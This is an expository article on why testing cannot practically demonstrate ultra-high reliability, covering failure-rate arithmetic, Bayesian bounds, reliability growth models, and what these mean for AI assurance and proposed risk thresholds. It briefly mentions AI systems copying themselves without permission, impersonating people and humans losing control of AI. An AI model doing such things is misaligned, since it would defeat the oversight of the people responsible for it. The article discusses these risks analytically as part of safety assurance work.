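# The statistical limits of proving very high reliability by testing, and what they mean for AI

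## Failure rates and the target of one failure in a billion hours

Reliability engineers estimate how often systems fail and work to make them fail less often. For most products, they can base the estimate on observed failures. A light bulb manufacturer, for example, can run a few thousand bulbs, count how many burn out, and calculate an average life. But for a few kinds of systems, such as aircraft flight controls and nuclear shutdown equipment, society wants dangerous failures to be so rare that nobody could expect to see one during testing.

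In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers reached much the same conclusion about software in that class. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that testing cannot demonstrate such reliability in any practical amount of time, and that repeated rounds of testing and fixing do not solve the problem. Their argument has become relevant to artificial intelligence because AI developers depend on testing more heavily than aircraft makers do.

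### Faults, failures and random inputs

Suppose a car park's payment machine calculates every fee correctly, except that it charges thirty days too many for stays that run past midnight on the last day of a month. This mistake in the program is a *fault*, and it is present from the day of installation, even if no one has yet parked overnight at the end of a month. A *failure* is an event in which the system does something it must not do, such as overcharging a driver who returns on the morning of the 1st. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, per customer, or (for a vehicle) per mile.

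The failure rate depends on who parks there. The same faulty program may run for years without a wrong bill at a supermarket that locks its gates at ten in the evening, but at an airport it fails every month. Engineers call the distribution of inputs and situations that a system meets in real use its *operational profile*. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

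Testing also requires a way to recognize failures. If a tester feeds the machine ten thousand invented stays, a person with the tariff sheet or a second program has to identify the wrong fees. That person or program is called the *oracle*. Butler and Finelli remark that a test often takes much longer than the program's own run because the tester must determine whether each answer is correct.

A program doesn't wear out like a light bulb, but it can still have a failure rate because its inputs arrive at random. Given the same input and the same internal state, the car park program produces the same bill every time, so it always gets the overnight stay at the end of the month wrong and the ordinary afternoon right. Butler and Finelli concede that a program, taken by itself, is simply correct or incorrect. But nobody controls which drivers arrive or when they leave, so the stays that trigger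 the error, and the failures that result, occur at random.

Let *p* be the probability that a single input leads to a failure, and assume *p* is constant. The chance that *n* inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the system receives *K* inputs per hour, then *n* = *Kt* after *t* hours, and for small *p* this chance is very close to 1 − e^(−*Kpt*). The product *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

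Butler and Finelli give the example of a flight-control program that reads data ten times a second, and so handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. For the chance of a failure during the flight to be at most one in a billion, the chance of failure per input must be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

They sort systems into three bands by failure rate. The last column below converts the rates into the average time between failures for a system that runs day and night.

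| Band | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | more than 10⁻³ | less than six weeks |
| Moderate reliability | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ | six weeks to about 1,100 years |
| Ultra-high reliability | less than 10⁻⁷ | more than about 1,100 years |

The most common figure in the literature is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. This lies well inside the last band.

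### Where the billion hours come from

The target of one failure in a billion hours comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is most concerned with "catastrophic failure conditions", which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. In an earlier circular, the FAA told designers to make such conditions "extremely improbable". The current circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes acceptable ways to show compliance, but applicants may use others.

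In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) derive a numerical target from a requirement they quote, that a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that none is anticipated in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The aeroplanes of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, at about 90 minutes each, which is 150 million to 1.5 billion flight hours. To make a catastrophic failure unlikely over that time, the rate must be no higher than about one in a billion hours. This figure is only accurate to an order of magnitude. At the top of the range, a rate of exactly one in a billion hours would still mean one or two expected failures.

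Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a critical system fails catastrophically once in a billion hours on average, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. That probability implies around 100 million flying hours in total, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini consider the target reasonable because the system is probably one of many on board. Ten independent systems that each just met the target would together give the fleet a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

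Littlewood and Strigini also note that the aviation figure, as usually quoted in 1993, excluded software faults. They consider it unreasonable for a regulator to leave software out while quantifying every other risk. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building the same functions in hardware, because design faults come from complexity and an equally complex circuit would be about as hard to validate.

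Other industries have set targets as demanding, using units that suit each system. Littlewood and Strigini cite an air traffic control computer that may be out of service for no more than three seconds a year, and a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its natural measure is the probability that it will fail on a given occasion when it is needed.

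### Achieving a rate, demonstrating it and being confident of it

A system can meet a target without anyone being able to show that it does. A short program may contain no faults, and so have a failure rate of zero, while its owner can report only a year of running without trouble. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat building a dependable system and validating it as separate problems, and the limit they describe applies to validation. It may still be possible to build a system that fails less than once in a billion hours, but testing alone will not reveal whether somebody has, since a direct test would need about a billion hours without a failure.

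In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that an assurance case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) should deliver two judgments: how safe the system is, and how confident the assessors can be in that assessment. The two are easy to confuse because both may be expressed as probabilities. If assessors are 95 per cent confident that a system has less than one failure in a billion hours, the failure rate is a claim about the system, but the 95 per cent is a claim about the assessors. On Bloomfield and Rushby's reading, they should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

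The remaining doubt can matter more than the claimed rate. An assessor might be 95 per cent confident that a system fails once in a billion hours, but believe that if she is wrong, the true rate is more like once in ten thousand hours. Averaged over both possibilities, she should expect about one failure in 200,000 hours, which is 5,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 5 per cent chance that the claim is wrong, so better evidence for the claim would reduce the average far more than lowering the claimed rate to one failure in a trillion hours, which would barely change it.

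### Why the question arises for AI

Aviation can manage with limited testing because testing is only part of the case for an aircraft's safety. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the engineers of a critical system aim to understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with each of them. Tests then add support to a belief the engineers already have good reason to hold.

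Developers of machine learning systems lack much of that understanding. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until a system behaves well on its examples, and the developers hope that it will behave equally well on similar ones. They cannot yet justify that hope as an aircraft engineer would have to. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers have to fall back on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which they think provide very little confidence. The two describe themselves as outsiders to AI, and they apply the standard of flight control, which many uses of AI do not need to meet.

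Even for fairly ordinary uses, a system used on a larger scale needs a lower failure rate. Suppose a language model answers a billion requests a day. If it fails on one request in a billion, that is one failure a day. A rate of one in a million, which would be excellent for most consumer software, means a thousand failures a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of failure. A thousand bad recipes are a nuisance, but a thousand sets of usable instructions for making a nerve agent would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even minor risks may become intolerable when AI systems repeat them on a vast scale.

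Proposed safety targets for self-driving cars fall in the same range as those for aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or roughly one in four million hours at an average of 25 miles an hour. They report a widely held view that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and they quote a Volkswagen chief executive who thought a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. A hundredfold improvement would mean one fatal accident in 400 million hours, and a thousandfold improvement one in four billion.

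Failure is also harder to define for a general-purpose model. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that safety is fairly simple to define for an aircraft: it should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. People can use an AI system in countless ways, and the possible harms are just as varied. Russell instead proposes "behavioral red lines", which are specific things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without human permission, passing itself off as a person or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Such rules at least give an oracle something definite to check, but a system could follow all of them and still cause harm that nobody had listed.

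### Numerical limits proposed for advanced AI

Safety regulators in many industries state how much risk they will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, asked whether AI companies and their regulators should do the same. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They contrast it with a capability threshold, a level of ability, for instance in biology or hacking, at which a developer must add safeguards. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but a risk threshold applies directly to what society cares about. A company that sets one in advance will also find it harder to argue afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

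Koessler and colleagues propose no figure of their own. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and that for now neither companies nor regulators base a decision on a risk threshold alone.

Russell wanted proof that AI companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million, which he described as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes him on this in response to ratings of the companies' safety practices, published in December 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he gave the same number in pre-trial testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, but applied it to human extinction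 and justified it by comparison with the background risk from asteroids. A few weeks later he told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level of extinction risk would presumably be "zero". The figure is therefore better read as a rough indication of what the public might tolerate than as the result of a calculation.

Russell's ceiling of one in a hundred million per year works out to about one in a trillion per hour. That is a thousand times stricter than the aviation figure, but it covers all advanced AI everywhere, while the aviation figure covers one system on one aircraft. His ceiling is not especially severe compared with other limits on large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that, across industries and countries, the acceptable annual likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million down to one in a hundred billion. By the stricter standards in that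 range, allowing a one in a hundred million annual chance of everyone dying would be lenient.

Some AI researchers give probabilities far above Russell's limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported estimates of 10 or 20 per cent for an AI catastrophe, and sometimes far more. Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10 per cent over the next decade. That is about 1 per cent a year, or a million times Russell's limit.

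These numbers are personal judgments, not counts of failures. In the same Gulf News article, the computing professor Hussein Abbass calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific". Russell testified that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates come from. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports the physicist Max Tegmark's demand that the companies calculate the probability of losing control, which he calls the "Compton constant". This demand is for an estimate of the probability, not a limit on it.

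No developer or legislature appears to have adopted a numerical ceiling of this kind by the autumn of 2026. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Sixteen companies promised at that year's AI summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording allowed them to define the thresholds by capability. The provisions of the EU's AI Act that Koessler and colleagues cite require measures in proportion to the severity and probability of a risk, but do not set an acceptable probability.

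More recent evidence is indirect. Gulf News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge that year to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. The same month, Russell said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that developers should have to show that a system has the necessary safety properties before releasing it, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines do. This suggests he thought no such requirement yet existed.

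A ceiling would in any case face what Koessler and colleagues consider the main objection. Past incidents provide little data, so risk estimates have to come mostly from models and expert opinion, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates.

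## What a run of tests without failure can show

Convenient estimates are harder to justify with test results than with expert opinion. The best possible test result is no failures. Suppose engineers finish a system, leave it unchanged, and run it without failure for *T* hours on inputs that match its operational profile. They want to know how low a failure rate they can claim.

### The classical bound

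If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). At one failure per thousand hours, for example, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first 100 hours, a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 and a 5 per cent chance of surviving 3,000. So if a system runs for 3,000 hours without failing, either its true failure rate is below one per thousand hours or something has happened that had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per thousand hours.

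The same reasoning works for any rate. Setting e^(−λ*T*) equal to 0.05 gives *T* = −ln(0.05)/λ, which is nearly 3/λ. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the engineers need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The table gives the test length for other rates and confidence levels, assuming one copy of the system runs continuously.

| Failure rate to be shown | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
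|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 29 days | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 8 years | 34 years | 53 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 790 years | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 79,000 years | 342,000 years | 525,000 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent lengthens the test by only about half. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes a test ten times as long at any given confidence level.

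For a system that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, the same multiples apply to the number of demands. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands requires 3,000 demands without a failure (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*). Tests of this kind can be practical. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 99 per cent confidence requires about 46,000 demands, and reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

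Not every industry accepts this arithmetic as a basis for approving software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), which criticises the whole method, notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes a table of the required hours. The strictest class requires 3 billion hours at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 billion at 99 per cent. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, has no equivalent, on the ground that the available methods of predicting software reliability were not trustworthy enough.

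### What one failure does to the bound

If one failure occurs, a test can still support the same claim, but it must run longer. The chance of seeing at most one failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*)(1 + λ*T*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*T* reaches about 4.7, so the test must last 4.7/λ hours instead of 3/λ. The tables in *MIL-STD-690D*, a US military standard for qualifying parts by their failure rate, use much the same multiples. Showing a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence takes about 299,000 hours with no failures, 474,000 with one and 629,000 with two. For the billion-hour target, one failure would add about 200,000 years to the test.

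If the engineers have planned only 3/λ hours of testing and one failure occurs, their confidence in the original claim drops from 95 to 80 per cent. STAT COE (2013), a US defence centre for test statistics, describes a popular rule of thumb, the "three times rule", by which testers plan for this outcome. The tester runs the equipment for three times the average time between failures she hopes to show, and allows one failure.

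Allowances like these are better suited to testing light bulbs than flight controls. Few engineers would record a dangerous software failure and continue the test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, observe that customers for safety-critical software commonly demand the removal of every known fault, so engineers must find and repair the cause of a failure. Because the repair may have introduced a new fault, Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as a new one, as a precaution. The count of failure-free hours then restarts at zero, unless the history of failures and repairs can serve as evidence.

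### The Bayesian version

Strictly, the classical bound means only that a system with a failure rate of λ or worse would pass such a test at most 5 per cent of the time. Someone deciding whether to board the aircraft would rather know the probability that this particular system will fail. Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian statistics because it gives that probability directly. The assessor writes down a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. The drawback is that she has to state her prior opinion in numbers.

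Littlewood and Strigini use a gamma distribution as the prior. It is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, both positive:

p(λ) = *b*^*a* λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ) / Γ(*a*)

Γ(*a*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. The average failure rate under this prior is *a*/*b*, so using it is roughly like having already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. After *x* failures in *t*₀ hours of testing, the posterior is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *t*₀ in place of *b*.

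To predict how the system will do next, the assessor takes the chance of surviving a further *t* hours at a given rate, e^(−λ*t*), and averages it over all the rates in her posterior. If the test produced no failures, the result is

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = ((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

An assessor who wants to bring no opinion of her own might try to make *a* and *b* almost zero. That works when the test has produced some failures, but with none the posterior no longer adds up to a finite total and is useless for prediction. Littlewood and Strigini instead give every failure rate the same prior weight, which amounts to setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The formula then shrinks to

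P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability of no failure is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing has even odds of running for another year without failing, and an assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a failure on the next ten-hour flight is still about 1 per cent. The odds improve with testing because the assessor learns more about the system, whose failure rate stays the same throughout the test.

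With the flat prior, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀ is 95 per cent, the same figure as the classical confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini expect Bayesian and classical answers generally to agree within a factor of about ten, unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs.

They also admit that the flat prior is unrealistic. It gives as much weight to rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as to rates between zero and one, and no assessor of a flight-control system believes that. So they ask what someone with real opinions about the failure rate would have to believe.

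### A million-hour claim from 1,000 hours of testing

In their example, a system must have at least even odds of running for a million hours (114 years), and the engineers have tested it for 1,000 hours (six weeks) without a failure. With these numbers, the survival formula gives one half for a range of priors. One has *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837. Before any testing, an assessor with this prior would have given the system a 45.8 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. Another has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 332,333, which gives a chance of 49.9 per cent before testing. In both cases, the six weeks of testing added almost nothing to the confidence the assessor already had.

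A system that lasts a million hours after a 1,000-hour test has survived 1,001,000 hours in all. Once it has passed the test, its probability of lasting the further million hours is therefore the prior chance of surviving 1,001,000 hours divided by the prior chance of surviving 1,000, whether or not the prior is a gamma distribution. For the result to be one half, the first chance must be half the second. An assessor who was almost sure that the system would pass must therefore have given it nearly even odds of lasting a million hours before the test began.

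A pass is more informative to an assessor who thought failure likely. If she gave the system only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the 1,000 hours, then a prior chance of 25 per cent for the million hours is enough, because the pass doubles it to 50 per cent. But it would be peculiar to believe both that the system is as likely as not to fail within six weeks and that it has a one in four chance of running for more than a century. She might believe this of a design that is either sound or badly broken, but she would need evidence from the design itself to defend it.

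### Running many copies at once

Software is quicker to test than light bulbs because copies cost almost nothing and a fast computer can process a day's inputs in seconds. So three billion hours of operation need not take 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli first considered testing many copies of a system at once. In a traditional life test, the tester runs *n* copies, replaces any that fail, and stops after *r* failures. The expected duration is μ*r*/*n*, where μ is the average time to failure of one copy. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a failure rate ten times stricter than the usual target, so μ is 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought that projects could rarely afford more than ten copies, because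 the fault-tolerant systems they had in mind were very expensive.

Even the 114 years of testing would show very little, since a single failure is a poor basis for judging the system. If the tester accepts only a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good system and stops at the first failure, she has a better than even chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. To cut the risk of accepting the worse system to about 1 per cent, she has to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years on average with 10,000 copies. She could accept a good system earlier, once the copies had run for a total of 8.2 billion hours with fewer than three failures, but that would still take 93 years. For the ordinary target of one failure in a billion hours, 10,000 copies would need to run without a failure for 34 years.

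Daniels and Tudor object to adding up the hours of separate copies at all. They argue that a million copies running for an hour each give no assurance that any copy will run for two hours. They describe a program with a counter that goes back to zero after 65,535, so the program works correctly 65,535 times in a row and is certain to give a wrong answer the next time. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without trouble and fails the next day.

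The leap-day program shows how badly tests on parallel copies can mislead. If 10,000 copies had run over those four years, they would have collected 350 million failure-free hours. By the classical bound, that supports a failure rate below one in 100 million hours at 95 per cent confidence, but every copy would have failed together the next day.

Ladkin and Littlewood would not apply the formula to these programs as they stand. They require that the software carry nothing over from one test to the next, or that the tester treat everything between two restarts as one long input. For the program with the counter, a single test would then have to cover the whole run from switching on to switching off. The leap-day program needs tests with the calendar set to many different dates, in the proportions it will meet in service. These conditions are reasonable, but engineers can meet them only if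 they know about the counter or the calendar. The dispute is mainly about whether engineers can establish the conditions in practice. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves doubt that anyone could validly establish them for an operating system that runs for long periods between restarts.

### Running tests faster than real time

Butler and Finelli's second possibility was to speed up the tests. If a system receives few inputs, many years of its operation amount to a manageable number of tests. Suppose it receives *K* inputs an hour and must run for *t* hours with a failure probability of at most *P*. If each test takes a time *R*, the expected time to the first failure of a system that just meets the target is *RKt*/*P*. The table uses the same target as before (a one in a billion chance of failure in ten hours) and tests that each take a tenth of a second.

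| Inputs received in service | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Ultra-high reliability looks testable for a system with one input a day, but Butler and Finelli were cautious about this result. The flight-control systems that concerned them have to read data at least ten times a second, and the tester cannot change that. Slow systems also tend to do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic, and the oracle needs time as well. The times in the table are again average waits for a first failure. A tester would need about three times as long to get 95 per cent confidence from a failure-free test.

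Computers have since become much faster. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test of a control algorithm already in service, at the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, using ordinary hardware. Most of that time went on the oracle, which checks whether each output is correct. The algorithm alone could process around a million inputs a second.

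At 320 tests a second, one core takes about four hours to run the 4.6 million tests needed to support a failure probability of at most one in a million with 99 per cent confidence. A small program may not need statistics if every possible input can be tested. For example, an input of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million possible values, and Ashmore calculates that 32 cores could try them all within a day.

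Testing even flight control software begins to look possible at such speeds. A program that reads data ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour, so one core could simulate an hour of flight in just under two minutes. Ten thousand cores could complete 3 billion hours in a little over a year. These estimates hold only if the program is as quick to test as Ashmore's algorithm and simulating the aircraft takes no extra time. Ashmore was less hopeful about real-time software. He estimated that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million hours would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he thought barely plausible.

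Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their original argument and conceded that faster and cheaper computers had made it feasible to run very large numbers of tests on simulated hardware. They also complained that other authors had credited them with a fixed ceiling they had never proposed, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They wrote that the reliability that testing can support depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget.

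But they added that once the number of tests is no longer the obstacle, other doubts become the main concern, particularly whether the oracle and the test harness are completely trustworthy. The harness is the equipment and software that feeds inputs to the system and simulates its surroundings.

### Doubts about the oracle and the harness

If an oracle overlooks half of all failures at random, the tester can compensate by running twice as many tests, but no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the oracle always overlooks. An oracle can easily have this flaw when the people who wrote it and the people who wrote the program worked from the same mistaken specification. Fast testing makes the problem worse, because nobody can check billions of results by hand. A language model that receives a billion requests a day handles 3 billion in three days, but a person or a program still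 has to judge every answer.

The harness can be wrong in ways that are just as hard to notice. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that a particular combination of inputs switches into a maintenance mode, in which it doesn't do its normal job. The supplier sees no reason to include maintenance sessions in the records of past use, so the combination never appears in them. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

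In their other example, a developer had deliberately tried to avoid making a program depend on GPS and had assured the assessors that it did not depend on it in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. A test without a jammer could have run for a very long time without exposing the problem.

### How doubt limits the claim

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide the general argument for working out how much such doubts matter. They were writing about global catastrophes, and in particular about whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When a risk assessment puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, they argue, that is the chance on condition that the assessment contains no serious mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

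P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the official estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument behind that estimate is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is about one in a million.

The chance that the tests are unrepresentative adds to the expected failure rate, by the same averaging as for the assessor who was only 95 per cent sure of her claim. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a bad harness or oracle or a wrong operational profile has made the tests unrepresentative, and that in this case the system passes every test but fails once in 10,000 hours in real use. This adds 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, to the expected failure rate per hour. The table adds this to the expected rate from a representative test, which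 is 1/*t*₀ under the flat prior.

| Failure-free test hours | Expected failures per million hours if the tests are certainly representative | Expected failures per million hours with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 | 2 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 billion | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

For the first 10,000 hours, the doubt makes almost no difference to the expected failure rate. By a million hours it accounts for half of that rate, so further testing can at most halve it. Even after 10 billion hours without failure, the engineers would still expect about one failure per million hours, which is a thousand times the aviation target.

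Longer testing can't remove doubt about whether the test is representative, because a system could pass an unrepresentative test whether or not it was reliable. A pass can even increase the doubt slightly. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the test is unrepresentative, in which case any system would pass, and that a representative test would have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a failure. If the system passes, the probability that the test is unrepresentative rises to about 2 per cent, because a pass was more likely on an unrepresentative test.

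When the estimated probability of failure is already close to zero, almost any error in the argument behind it means that the true figure is higher, because there is hardly any room below. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt works in both directions for ordinary probabilities, where misleading tests could also mean that the system is better than they suggest.

A more serious difficulty is that the two numbers in the example, 1 per cent and one in 10,000 hours, are guesses. If an unrepresentative test would conceal a rate of only one in a million hours, the limit falls to one in 100 million hours. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are seldom available, but they gather some evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. In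 a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying. This evidence does not measure the reliability of a test harness, but it makes it very hard to justify a chance of only one in 100,000 that the test is unrepresentative, which the aviation target would require if the hidden rate were one in 10,000 hours.

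Ord and colleagues also deny that the situation is hopeless. A second, independent argument helps because both are less likely to be wrong than one alone. If the engineers built another harness and oracle, and each version had an independent 1 per cent chance of hiding the same problem, the chance that both did so would be one in 10,000. The limit would fall to one failure in 100 million hours, which is still ten times the aviation target's failure rate. Independence would also be hard to achieve, because two teams working from the same specification can both inherit its mistakes.

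## What repeated testing and fixing can show

So far the engineers have tested a finished program without changing it. Real programs get most of their testing earlier, while programmers are still repairing them. Littlewood notes that many projects budget for little or no operational testing of the completed design. Such a project may have a long record of failures and repairs but only a few hours of running the release version.

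Reliability growth models are an attempt to use that record. Testers run the program on inputs that match its operational profile until it fails. Programmers repair the fault, and the testers start again, recording how long the program runs before each failure. After several dozen rounds they have a list of times, which usually grow longer. Engineers fit a curve to these times to estimate the current failure rate, then extend the curve to estimate how much more testing they need to reach their target. The failure rate estimate applies to the latest version, even if that version has hardly run.

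### Three growth models

The simplest model dates from 1972 and takes its name from its inventors, Jelinski and Moranda. The program starts with *N* faults, each fault causes failures at the same rate φ, and every repair removes exactly one fault. After *i* repairs the failure rate is

λ = φ(*N* − *i*)

If a program has 50 faults that each cause a failure once in 1,000 hours, it fails every 20 hours at first, every 100 hours after 40 repairs, and never again after all 50. *Reliability growth models*, a web page that accompanies a software engineering textbook, presents this model as a graph on which the failure rate falls in equal steps.

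In the Littlewood–Verrall model, repairs have uncertain results. The failure rate before the *i*th failure is a random draw from the gamma distribution of the previous section, with *a* = α and *b* = ψ(*i*). The function ψ(*i*) increases with each repair, often along a straight line. The average failure rate is then α/ψ(*i*), and

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = (ψ(*i*) / (ψ(*i*) + *t*))^α

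A single repair can leave the program worse than before, but the average rate declines as repairs accumulate. It never reaches zero.

The Duane model is older and comes from work on mechanical and electrical equipment. It contains no faults at all, only a curve. If engineers divide the number of failures so far by the hours of testing so far, the result falls as a power of the testing time, *Kt*^(−α), and the current failure rate is

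λ(*t*) = (1 − α)*Kt*^(−α)

If α is one half, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes a hundred times the testing. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *Reliability Growth Models*, a British reference text, covers how to use the Duane model to plan a test programme and monitor its progress.

These models predict very different futures for the same program. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the program becomes perfect after a fixed number of repairs, while in the other two it keeps failing, but ever more rarely. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, observe that growth models tend to work over the short term but lose their predictive power over much longer running times.

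### Why returns diminish

Suppose a program has only three faults, which would cause failures every 10, 1,000 and 100,000 hours on average. Testers run the program for 1,000 hours, and programmers correctly repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. The chance that a fault with rate λ has stayed hidden for *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying this by λ gives the fault's expected failure rate after those *t* hours.

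| Average time between failures from the fault | Chance that it remains after 1,000 hours | Expected failure rate from it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | almost zero | almost zero |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 1 in 2,700 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 1 in 101,000 hours |

These 1,000 hours cut the program's expected failure rate by a factor of more than 250, from one per 10 hours to one per 2,600 hours. Another 1,000 hours would cut it by a factor of less than three.

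Littlewood and Strigini attribute the slowdown to two effects that reinforce each other. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining ones take longer to find. The remaining faults also cause fewer failures, so fixing each one improves reliability less.

### A worst case for any number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield turned this reasoning into a limit that depends only on the number of faults and the hours of testing. After *t* hours, a very frequent fault has almost certainly gone and a very rare one contributes little. The most troublesome fault lies in between. The expression λe^(−λ*t*) is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*), with e about 2.718. In the table, this is the fault that shows itself once in 1,000 hours. No fault can contribute more than 1/(e*t*), whatever its rate, so for a program that began with *N* faults

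expected failure rate after *t* hours ≤ *N* / (e*t*)

The result holds if programmers repair every fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure, if repairing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others, and if the operational profile stays the same.

For a program with 100 faults and a target of one failure in a billion hours, *t* = 100/(e × 10⁻⁹), or about 37 billion hours (4.2 million years) of running. This is about twelve times the 3 billion failure-free hours that the classical bound requires at 95 per cent confidence. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the classical one comes with a confidence level, while Bishop and Bloomfield's is based on an upper limit on the average failure rate.

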